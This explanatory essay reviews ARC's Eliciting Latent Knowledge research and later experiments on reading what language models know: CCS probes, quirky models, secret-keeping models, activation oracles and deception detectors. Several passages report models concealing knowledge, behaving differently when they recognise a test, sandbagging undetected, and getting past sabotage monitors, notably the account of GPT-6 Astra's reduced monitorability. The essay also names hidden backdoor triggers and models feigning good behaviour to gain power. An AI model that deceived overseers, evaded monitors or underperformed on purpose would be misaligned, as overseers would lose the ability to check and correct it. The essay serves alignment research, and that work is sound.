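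By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly set this work aside, although other researchers have tested anomaly detectors on trained models. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Mike Winer writes that the hope seems sensible when stated in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

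### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center also wanted to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates each of the model's outputs. They then search for inputs that make the detector fire, and train the model to trigger it less often. If the detector fires on one input in a billion, they need about a billion runs to see a single case.

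Understanding the system could make this take much less computation. Suppose the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the developers know from the system's structure that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

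In the same example, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, if the model has learned to misbehave in some circumstance that makes all three conditions true together. An explanation that leaves out this connection between the conditions is worse than no explanation, because it makes the model look safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests a small version of the problem. It estimates how often a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would output a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). The models had one to four layers. The paper compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token, with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling,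 and importance sampling did best.

That result was awkward for ARC because importance sampling depends on being able to find bad inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers might never find an input that triggers this detection. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases, but they had yet to show that promise in these experiments.

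### No coincidences

Everything so far depends on explanations existing. ARC believes that every surprising mathematical fact has one, and that in the right formal language it would be little longer than a statement of the fact. In 2025, the ARC researcher Eric Neyman gave a precise version of this no-coincidence principle, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which map different strings of 3*n* bits to different strings of the same length.

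When *n* = 10, about a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled strings at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning into a string that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. So if a circuit turns none of them into such a string, there ought to be a reason. The conjecture is that some fast program can check explanations of why this happens. The program would accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property, and would accept none for at least 99% of random circuits.

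Even a proof of this would show only that people could check explanations, and ARC also has to find them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano judges these separately. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way.

### Competing with random sampling

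In 2025, ARC adopted a measurable target. Its matching sampling principle is that, for any type of network, a program can use a network's weights and a suitable explanation to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Averaging the output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. If ε is 0.01, for example, the program has the time that 10,000 runs take, and its squared error must be no more than a ten-thousandth of the variance.

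The program must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Winer gives the rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a model receives 20 random bits and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried so far. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average output. If the only available explanation suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic program has to return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in its input connects those 100 cases with the rest.

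Winer's reason for this is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Good behaviour on the inputs people test may therefore reveal little about behaviour on other inputs. The inputs a model will receive come from nature and haven't been optimised to fool anyone, so ARC is willing to learn about them from samples.

*Competing with sampling* also explains how such a program could keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a first estimate gives 50%. Sampling reveals the difference after about 10,000 runs. If several parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include that connection, as in the three-bit example. If only 10 of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation only needs to identify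 those 10 bits, and the program can try every combination.

The obvious way to cheat is to write the answer into the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prevents this by requiring a single explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's parameters, to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more useful version of the principle, developers must also be able to find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network. If finding it took exactly as long as training, producing a safe system would take twice as long. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though it is hard to reconcile with the original demand for a competitive solution.

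### Which networks ARC can handle

The first problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) solved in this framework involves no learning. Given a set of random directions in a high-dimensional space, ARC's algorithm estimates how often another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. ARC says the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. Related methods estimate how often random logical formulas are true.

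A larger result followed in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights when given random inputs. In an MLP, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and estimates how the units' values are distributed one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks the averages, how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of these statistics, called cumulants, takes longer but gives a better estimate.

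On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, as ARC had hoped would happen with catastrophes. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width *n*, the algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a fairly small error, and units that compute polynomials. The units in the main experiments instead used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm performs worse on deeper networks.

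The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made less progress with training. In 2025 it was studying networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of weights is trained. Tracking the simplest cumulants may not work for these networks, because in the worst case the largest cumulants can be complicated ones. ARC reported substantial progress but no complete algorithm, and warned that a solution that works in theory might run more slowly than sampling.

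For fully trained networks, the best test is the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that have learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a model with 32 parameters, but it failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. The *AlgZoo* post argues that people probably won't fully understand models with billions of parameters until models with a few hundred are pretty easy to understand.

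Wu and colleagues succeeded with untrained networks of about 330,000 weights, so size doesn't explain ARC's failure on the 432-parameter model. Random weights contain no learned structure, so ARC's program can estimate their effects without any explanation. A trained network behaves as it does because of what it has learned. ELK is entirely about learned knowledge, so the successes with random networks don't address its hardest part.

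In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter claimed to have worked out the exact accuracy of the 432-parameter model, about 95.3%, from its weights. The claim came in a summary written by an AI model, and the commenter was keeping the code private, so it is weak evidence until others can check it.

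### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi was very sceptical of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) larger plans when he left. He thought the research might well produce some useful technique, but he gave the full agenda a much lower chance of success than the 10–20% he says ARC's researchers usually gave it. ARC's own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended his posts.

He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. Researchers can't expect an account of the network's weights to include the history behind a presidential election, so they have to accept some regularities in the data without explanation. But if they also accept without explanation that the model behaves nicely in tests, they would overlook a model that behaves nicely in order to gain power later.

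ARC couldn't solve this by trying to explain as much as possible. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, before it reached anything to do with deception. ARC therefore needed a way to direct the search towards what mattered, and Matolcsi didn't think ARC had one.

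An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed. Matolcsi answered that brute regularities would get in the way of that goal too. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use of the framework in alignment could avoid these regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

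Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, after his return. ARC no longer accepts that facts about a network's own computation may have no explanation. If a chess program is much less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to predict that from the program and the rules, more accurately than it could by playing a set of games. Only facts about data from an unknown source may go unexplained. Christiano wrote that if ARC fails on a purely computational problem, it won't be able to blame the data.

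He also thought ARC no longer needed to decide which behaviours to explain. One explanation should capture all the structure the network has learned, and the estimating program can spend additional time on unstructured details. ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to assume, and it would prefer simple ones. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a certain model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't assume it.

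This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it identifies a result that would count as failure. But it does so by setting a much harder goal. ARC now proposes to explain everything that large networks have learned, although it can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC hasn't tested the preference for simple facts, and he thinks that should wait until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

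### How much of ELK is left

ARC fell well short of its own timetable. In the ELK report it was optimistic about major progress in 2022, and in its plan from the end of that year it expected significant progress within six months. More than three years later, ARC still had no formal language for heuristic explanations, and Matolcsi says it had made creating one a low priority. The check for unusual causes had become optional. The strongest result, on random networks, addresses a narrower problem than any of the plan's three parts. Few people were doing the work (ARC lists five full-time researchers), but ARC knew roughly how small it was when it made the forecasts.

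The new agenda can still be read as an explanation of why the proposals failed. Most ELK proposals tried to favour an honest reporter without knowing how the predictor worked, and the breaker could always suppose that the predictor worked in some inconvenient way. Christiano now thinks that incomprehensible networks are at the root of the alignment problem. If he is right, ARC was sensible to stop designing penalties and try to understand networks instead. The failures don't prove him right, though. Some of ARC's counterexamples to penalties were weak, and a cleverer penalty might work even if nobody fully understood the predictor.

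ARC has kept part of the worst-case standard. Its matching sampling principle applies to every possible setting of a network's weights, even one an adversary chose, as long as someone supplies the right explanation. Christiano says ARC's methods would probably work even if powerful models always learn to do whatever is rewarded in training, which he considers a serious possibility. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a survey of alignment research, still lists the worst case as the agenda's target.

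Elsewhere, ARC has accepted average-case standards. The principle averages error over random questions, and the version for trained networks also averages over the randomness in training. The theorem about multilayer perceptrons averages over random weights. The final aim also tolerates a small probability of catastrophe, which the ELK game does not.

ARC also no longer expects to understand every finished network from its weights alone. Someone who scrambled a network as thoroughly as the attacker scrambles circuits in the backdoor game would defeat ARC's methods. ARC therefore proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Winer describes part of this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones, by finding a process that would typically produce the unusual weights. He admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says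 continued failure to find good ones "will be a huge red flag".

Even complete success at estimation might not protect the diamond. Christiano says an explanation would never yield the statement that a model is trying to take over. Developers could instead estimate how likely they would be to find something that looks horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when the model begins an attempt. But this fails if the model takes over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing, just as the SmartVault's owner learns nothing from footage a thief has faked. It would help to ask what they would find if they first shut down all the AI systems, though Christiano calls this "far from bulletproof". He writes that ARC will at some point have to define what it wants in terms of the *causes* of what people observe. That is close to the problem of the direct translator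 and the human simulator, and ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently.

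## Testing the practical version on trained models

While ARC worked on explaining small networks, other researchers tried to elicit knowledge from existing language models. They applied a method to a chosen model and counted how often the method gave the right answer, without requiring it to work in every plausible case. Such a count can show that a method is empirically adequate, but only if the experiment would have detected a human simulator.

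### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a reporter meets three conditions:

- The model knows something its supervisors don't. The best evidence for this is that the model uses the fact when it acts.
- The experimenters can check the truth.
- The score separates honest reports from what a human would believe.

The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose the supervisors get 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the model knows the answer to all of them. A human simulator then scores 95% and a direct translator 100%, but on the 50 questions that the supervisors get wrong, their scores are 0% and 100%. Experimenters should therefore report the score on those questions separately.

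The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because if experimenters can check an answer, somebody knows it. Experimenters can keep the answers from a less informed supervisor. They can also plant a secret in a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Or they can ask questions that people guess badly but that can be checked against records. None of these tests directly shows that a method works where nobody can check, which is what the SmartVault's owner needs. The owner still has to judge whether the uncheckable cases differ from the tested ones in a way that matters.

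### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find what a model takes to be true without using any human labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. It has three steps:

1. Write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
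2. Record the activations for both versions, and subtract the average of each group. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
3. Train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to give each version a probability of being true.

If the probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its loss is

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

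The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second term discourages a probe that assigns 50% to every statement. The penalty for doing so is 0.25, compared with only 0.0025 for assigning 95% and 5%.

On ten varied datasets, CCS did better than simply asking the model, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). CCS also uses no labels, so a human simulator can't gain an advantage by fitting labelling mistakes. But a human simulator can still get a perfect score. Someone who is sure that "Yes" is right is also sure that "No" is wrong, so a probe that tracks human beliefs can satisfy both terms of the CCS loss as well as one that tracks the truth.

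Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2023. When the prompt gave a character's opinion, CCS could end up sorting statements by whether the character agreed with them.

Canavan and colleagues repeated this test with more methods and more realistic data. They applied ARC's easy-questions strategy to a real model by training some probes on easy questions with known answers, asking which of two numbers is larger, and then testing them on harder material. In one experiment, they tested how well the methods identified correct solutions to school maths problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in the chosen solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by less than two.

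In another experiment, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct. Every method except ensembles of one type of probe followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The methods apparently found the model's most prominent feature regardless of what the prompt asked for, and that feature could be a supervisor's opinion.

Developers looking for misbehaviour also have few examples of it to learn from. Canavan and colleagues therefore tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random malicious sequence is scored as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75. It reached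 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

The 0.87 result is encouraging for the easy-questions strategy, because comparing numbers has little obvious connection with malicious code. But the researchers could tell which sequences were malicious, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform on an attack that people can't recognise.

The unsupervised probes had help they wouldn't get in real use. CCS divides statements into two groups without indicating which is true, and Canavan and colleagues chose the labelling that better matched the known answers. A developer could make that choice using a few easy questions, but would have to hope that it also holds for hard ones. Combining many probes sometimes helped, as did combining CCS with easy labelled questions, but neither was reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the answers,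 an inadequate method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

### Models with a known quirk

In 2024 Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced "quirky" models, which answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule if the name is Bob. The experimenters know both the truth and the rule behind the wrong answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that simple probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. So a probe can find a truth that a model computes but doesn't state, at least when the model's training included giving the right answer to prompts that name Alice.

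Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detection on versions of these models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Working with the research group EleutherAI, they trained detectors on what a model does in normal cases, then used them to flag departures from it. The normal cases were the easiest quarter of the questions, with names like Alice's. The test cases came from the hardest quarter, with a mixture of new names.

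The new names were necessary because every normal example in the original data mentioned Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that she was missing. With 16 names of each type, one standard detector did better on only one dataset and much worse on many.

The best detector with access to unlabelled test cases had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average was below 0.8 and many were close to chance. Llama hadn't properly learned the quirk in some of those tasks, so there was little to detect, but detection was also poor in two tasks where it had. Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

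On Mistral, the best detector also worked when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, scoring 0.93 on those cases and 0.96 on the others. This ability would be useful to the SmartVault's owner, since a faked diamond and a real one produce the same footage. But all these detectors look for statistically unusual activity rather than checking whether a known explanation still accounts for the model's output, so their failures are weak evidence about whether ARC's version could work.

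Fabien Roger and colleagues built a setup even closer to the SmartVault in 2023. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, the data consist of generated stories, questions about them, and measurements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers train on a trusted set where the measurements match the truth, then try to detect false measurements elsewhere. The trusted set corresponds to the vault's easy plans, and the false measurements correspond to tampered footage. This setup meets the third condition well because a reporter that just repeats the measurements gets every tampered case wrong.

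### Planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another tailors its advice to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A third obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing what it is.

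The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they let the first kind choose any word to give hints about, and it kept choosing the secret one. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using various tools.

The most effective tools worked only through the model's text. One started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. Another had the model write the user's next message, a role in which it hadn't learned to hide the secret. On direct questions, these methods let the auditor find the hidden instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the model's internals also helped, but less. Almost none of the tools revealed the secret word on direct questions.

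Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from internals by noting that a model can refuse to answer without computing its secret. If the secret isn't active in that reply, no tool can read it there. This is less of a problem in the SmartVault, where the predictor has to use its knowledge of the tampering to forecast the footage.

The success of the sentence-starting trick is harder to transfer to the vault. These models could already state the hidden information, and their training only taught them not to state it in certain situations. The vault's predictor has never described a theft in words, so starting a sentence for it may not get it to describe one.

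Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models were trained on little except their secrets, which left obvious traces in their activations. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation made the tools for reading internals less effective. The researchers warn that secrets that arise during ordinary, multi-stage training might be spread more widely through a network and be even harder to find.

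The closest thing to ARC's reporter so far is probably the activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to accept activations from another copy of itself as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. If *v* is an activation to examine and *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in the question, the oracle continues with

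*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

This rescales *v* to the same length as *h* and then adds it. The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model was following, yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive or a statement true, and requests for the words just before or after a passage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip, so the method could easily be competitive.

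Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on the secret-keeping models, although the oracles had never been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. An oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. It matched or beat the best methods that don't use internals on two of the three kinds of secret.

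The secret word wasn't in the text, so an oracle that only reconstructed the text and guessed from it would have had little chance of finding the word. The oracles therefore did extract information from the model that the text didn't contain. But their yes-or-no training used existing datasets with answers that people can check, so a direct translator and a human simulator would still do equally well on it. The word-prediction examples don't depend on human judgement, since the text itself supplies the answer, but none of them requires judging whether a statement is true.

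Oracles may be able to do better than these percentages. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the conversational data and the word-prediction task, and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger signal from the activations.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read internals without training an oracle. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations there affects the activations in the final layer, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. If *J* is the resulting matrix and *W* is the model's own final step for turning activations into word scores, the lens computes

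softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where norm rescales the result and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words for each activation *h*. Averaging over many prompts matters because it picks out concepts the model could mention in many situations, and not just the word it happens to be about to say.

The list included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased graders, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. In behavioural tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and similar models, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" when nothing in the output showed that the model had recognised a test. Suppressing those concepts could make the model show malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

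This last experiment suggests a way to test a lens reading when nobody can supply the correct label. If the lens indicates that a model represents a scenario as fictional, researchers can remove that concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, though they still have to interpret the change.

The lens misses most of what the model represents. When the concepts it does pick up are suppressed, the model can still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. For ELK, it matters which part would contain the knowledge that a thief has tampered with the camera. If the predictor needs complex reasoning to forecast an elaborate theft, the lens may be able to read some of that knowledge. If it forecasts the footage automatically, as people see a face without reasoning about its contours, the lens may show nothing.

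### Why deception detectors are hard to grade

Several groups, including Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, have trained probes to detect when a model is deceiving someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to tell whether such probes work. They accept that experimenters can often check whether a statement is false, but argue that it is difficult to establish what the model believed and why it made the statement.

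A model may make a false statement by reflex. If it has learned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it isn't necessarily trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum can play dead without a theory about what its predator thinks.

Apparent deception in these tests may also be role-play. In one popular test, a model is told that it is guarding classified documents under the White House and must hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

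The prompt might even change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. An experimenter who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore penalise a detector for correctly finding no deception.

Planting a belief by fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because the belief sometimes doesn't take hold, so researchers have to check whether it did. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking harder. Smith and colleagues see more promise in facts that affect what a model does as well as what it says, such as the user's gender in the secret-keeping experiments.

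Even a perfect deception detector might not solve ELK, because a human simulator may give wrong answers without intending to mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss the broader target of detecting any statement that contradicts what the model believes. This comes closer to ELK, but grading such a detector also requires knowing the model's beliefs.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

The clearest labels for deception come from models that write out a plan to deceive. Many language models write down their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues think labels based on this reasoning are sound for the models of 2025, because those models struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. They warned that later models might be able to deceive without written reasoning.

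OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

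OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. But Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations and includes results for cases where nobody tried to influence what the monitors saw. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline appeared at most output lengths.

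OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the system that raises those flags relies on written reasoning, part of the improvement could come from Astra writing less that looks suspicious. OpenAI would need to compare only the two models' actions to rule this out.

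Written reasoning is an easy case for elicitation because the model has already put its knowledge into human language. The decline of written reasoning from one model to the next somewhat supports ARC's worry that methods may stop working as models improve, though OpenAI noticed this decline and could report it.

### Training for honest answers

Developers can also try to train the model itself to answer honestly. In 2023 Burns and a different group of colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. They tested how reliably this brings out what the capable model already knows. The approach works only if the model learns to answer truthfully even though, as ARC argued, imitating the supervisor fits the labels better.

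Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, discarded the supervisor's labels altogether. Their algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score

*U* = α*P* − *I*.

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

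One of their experiments comes close to meeting all three conditions of a fair test. The model read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time, the same as when it trained on the correct answers. A model that simulated the annotators would have scored about 60%.

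The human figure comes from only 100 test pairs, so it could easily be off by five points, but that can't explain a gap of twenty. The annotators' answers were also perfectly consistent with each other, so avoiding contradictions couldn't have separated the truth from their beliefs. That separation must come mostly from *P*, which measures how well the labels predict each other.

The algorithm also did well on questions about common misconceptions, where it was right 91% of the time, compared with 63% for CCS and 92% for training on correct labels. These questions also tend to separate truth from popular belief, although the correct answers have been published and a model may have read them.

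The algorithm can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the algorithm which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't single out the sun. A year later, Canavan and colleagues tested a related algorithm that needs less compute, and its answers tracked the politics of a statement more closely than its accuracy. So the blog result shows that the algorithm can find the truth when truth is the most prominent consistent pattern, but a developer who can't check the answers won't know whether it is.

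Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant this way, and on average it scored about as well as one trained on human labels. But another AI model gave the scores, so this is evidence that the method is practical on a large scale, but little evidence about whether the assistant reports things its graders don't know.

Newer proposals try to reach the model's knowledge by changing the role it plays. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model that has access to the same internal computation and comments on what the main persona is doing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains the model with overseers of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks it during use to answer as if for an ideal overseer. When a similar idea came up in ARC's 2022 contest, ARC replied that the model might simulate an overseer only slightly better than any in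 the training data. An experiment could test this by keeping the best-informed overseers out of training and checking whether the model reports facts that only they would have caught.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing these concepts undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the training changed more than the model's answers to questions about itself.

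Developers could also reward a model for confessing after it misbehaves. This should help when the model would otherwise conceal something a grader can verify. But a grader can't tell an honest "nothing to confess" from a false one if it can't understand the misbehaviour, so the two reporters would again receive the same reward.

### Where an ontology mismatch could have appeared

Almost none of these experiments could have revealed an ontology mismatch (ARC's counterexample about hard-to-translate concepts), because the experimenters needed answers they could write down and score.

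| Experiment | What it had to find | Could a mismatch have appeared? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS and the later tests by Canavan and colleagues | Whether ordinary statements are true | Only slightly, since the questions use familiar concepts | No; the methods found other human concepts, such as political leaning |
| Quirky models and the anomaly tests by Johnston and colleagues | A correct answer, or a switch to a faulty rule | No; the questions are simple, and anomaly detection needs no translation | No |
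| Measurement tampering | False measurements in stories | No; people can understand every event | No |
| Secret-keeping models and activation oracles | A word, a gender or an instruction | No; the experimenters chose secrets with names | No |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts the model is ready to mention | Only as a gap, because the basic lens can show only concepts that are single words or parts of words | Unclear; most of the model's features lie outside what the lens picks up |
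| Deception probes | An intention to mislead | No; the tests use deceptions that people invented | No |
| Monitoring of Astra's reasoning | Signs of misbehaviour in text | Hardly; the reasoning is in human language | No; OpenAI attributes the decline to what Astra leaves out |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Correct answers despite faulty labels | Only slightly, since the answers are in human terms | No |
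| Blog authorship test by Wen and colleagues | A fact that people guess badly | Partly; the model may use unfamiliar clues, but the answer is a familiar concept | No; the model matched training on correct answers |

The blog test is the most informative of these. The model could evidently use clues that the annotators missed, and it still connected them to the human concept it had to report. But it had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many texts whose authors mention their gender, so it could have learned the connection there. The same applies to every language model in the table. A predictor trained mostly on camera footage and actuator signals, like the one in the SmartVault, would be much less likely to organise its knowledge in human terms.

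A better test would use a network that has never seen human language. ARC's Game of Life example would suit this. Researchers could train a network to forecast the grid while running the exact simulation themselves, so that they always know whether a glider has crossed a given area. The supervisor would be a program that receives only the number of live cells in each large block, so it would sometimes be wrong about the gliders. The researchers would train a reporter on cases the supervisor gets right and score it on cases the supervisor gets wrong.

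The researchers could then repeat this with larger networks and grids. If the forecasts showed that the larger networks were tracking the gliders, but reporters increasingly gave the program's mistaken answers, the researchers would have found ARC's counterexample in a trained model and could measure the size at which it began. If the reporters stayed honest at every size, that would be some evidence that the translation is easier than ARC feared, at least for objects as simple as gliders.
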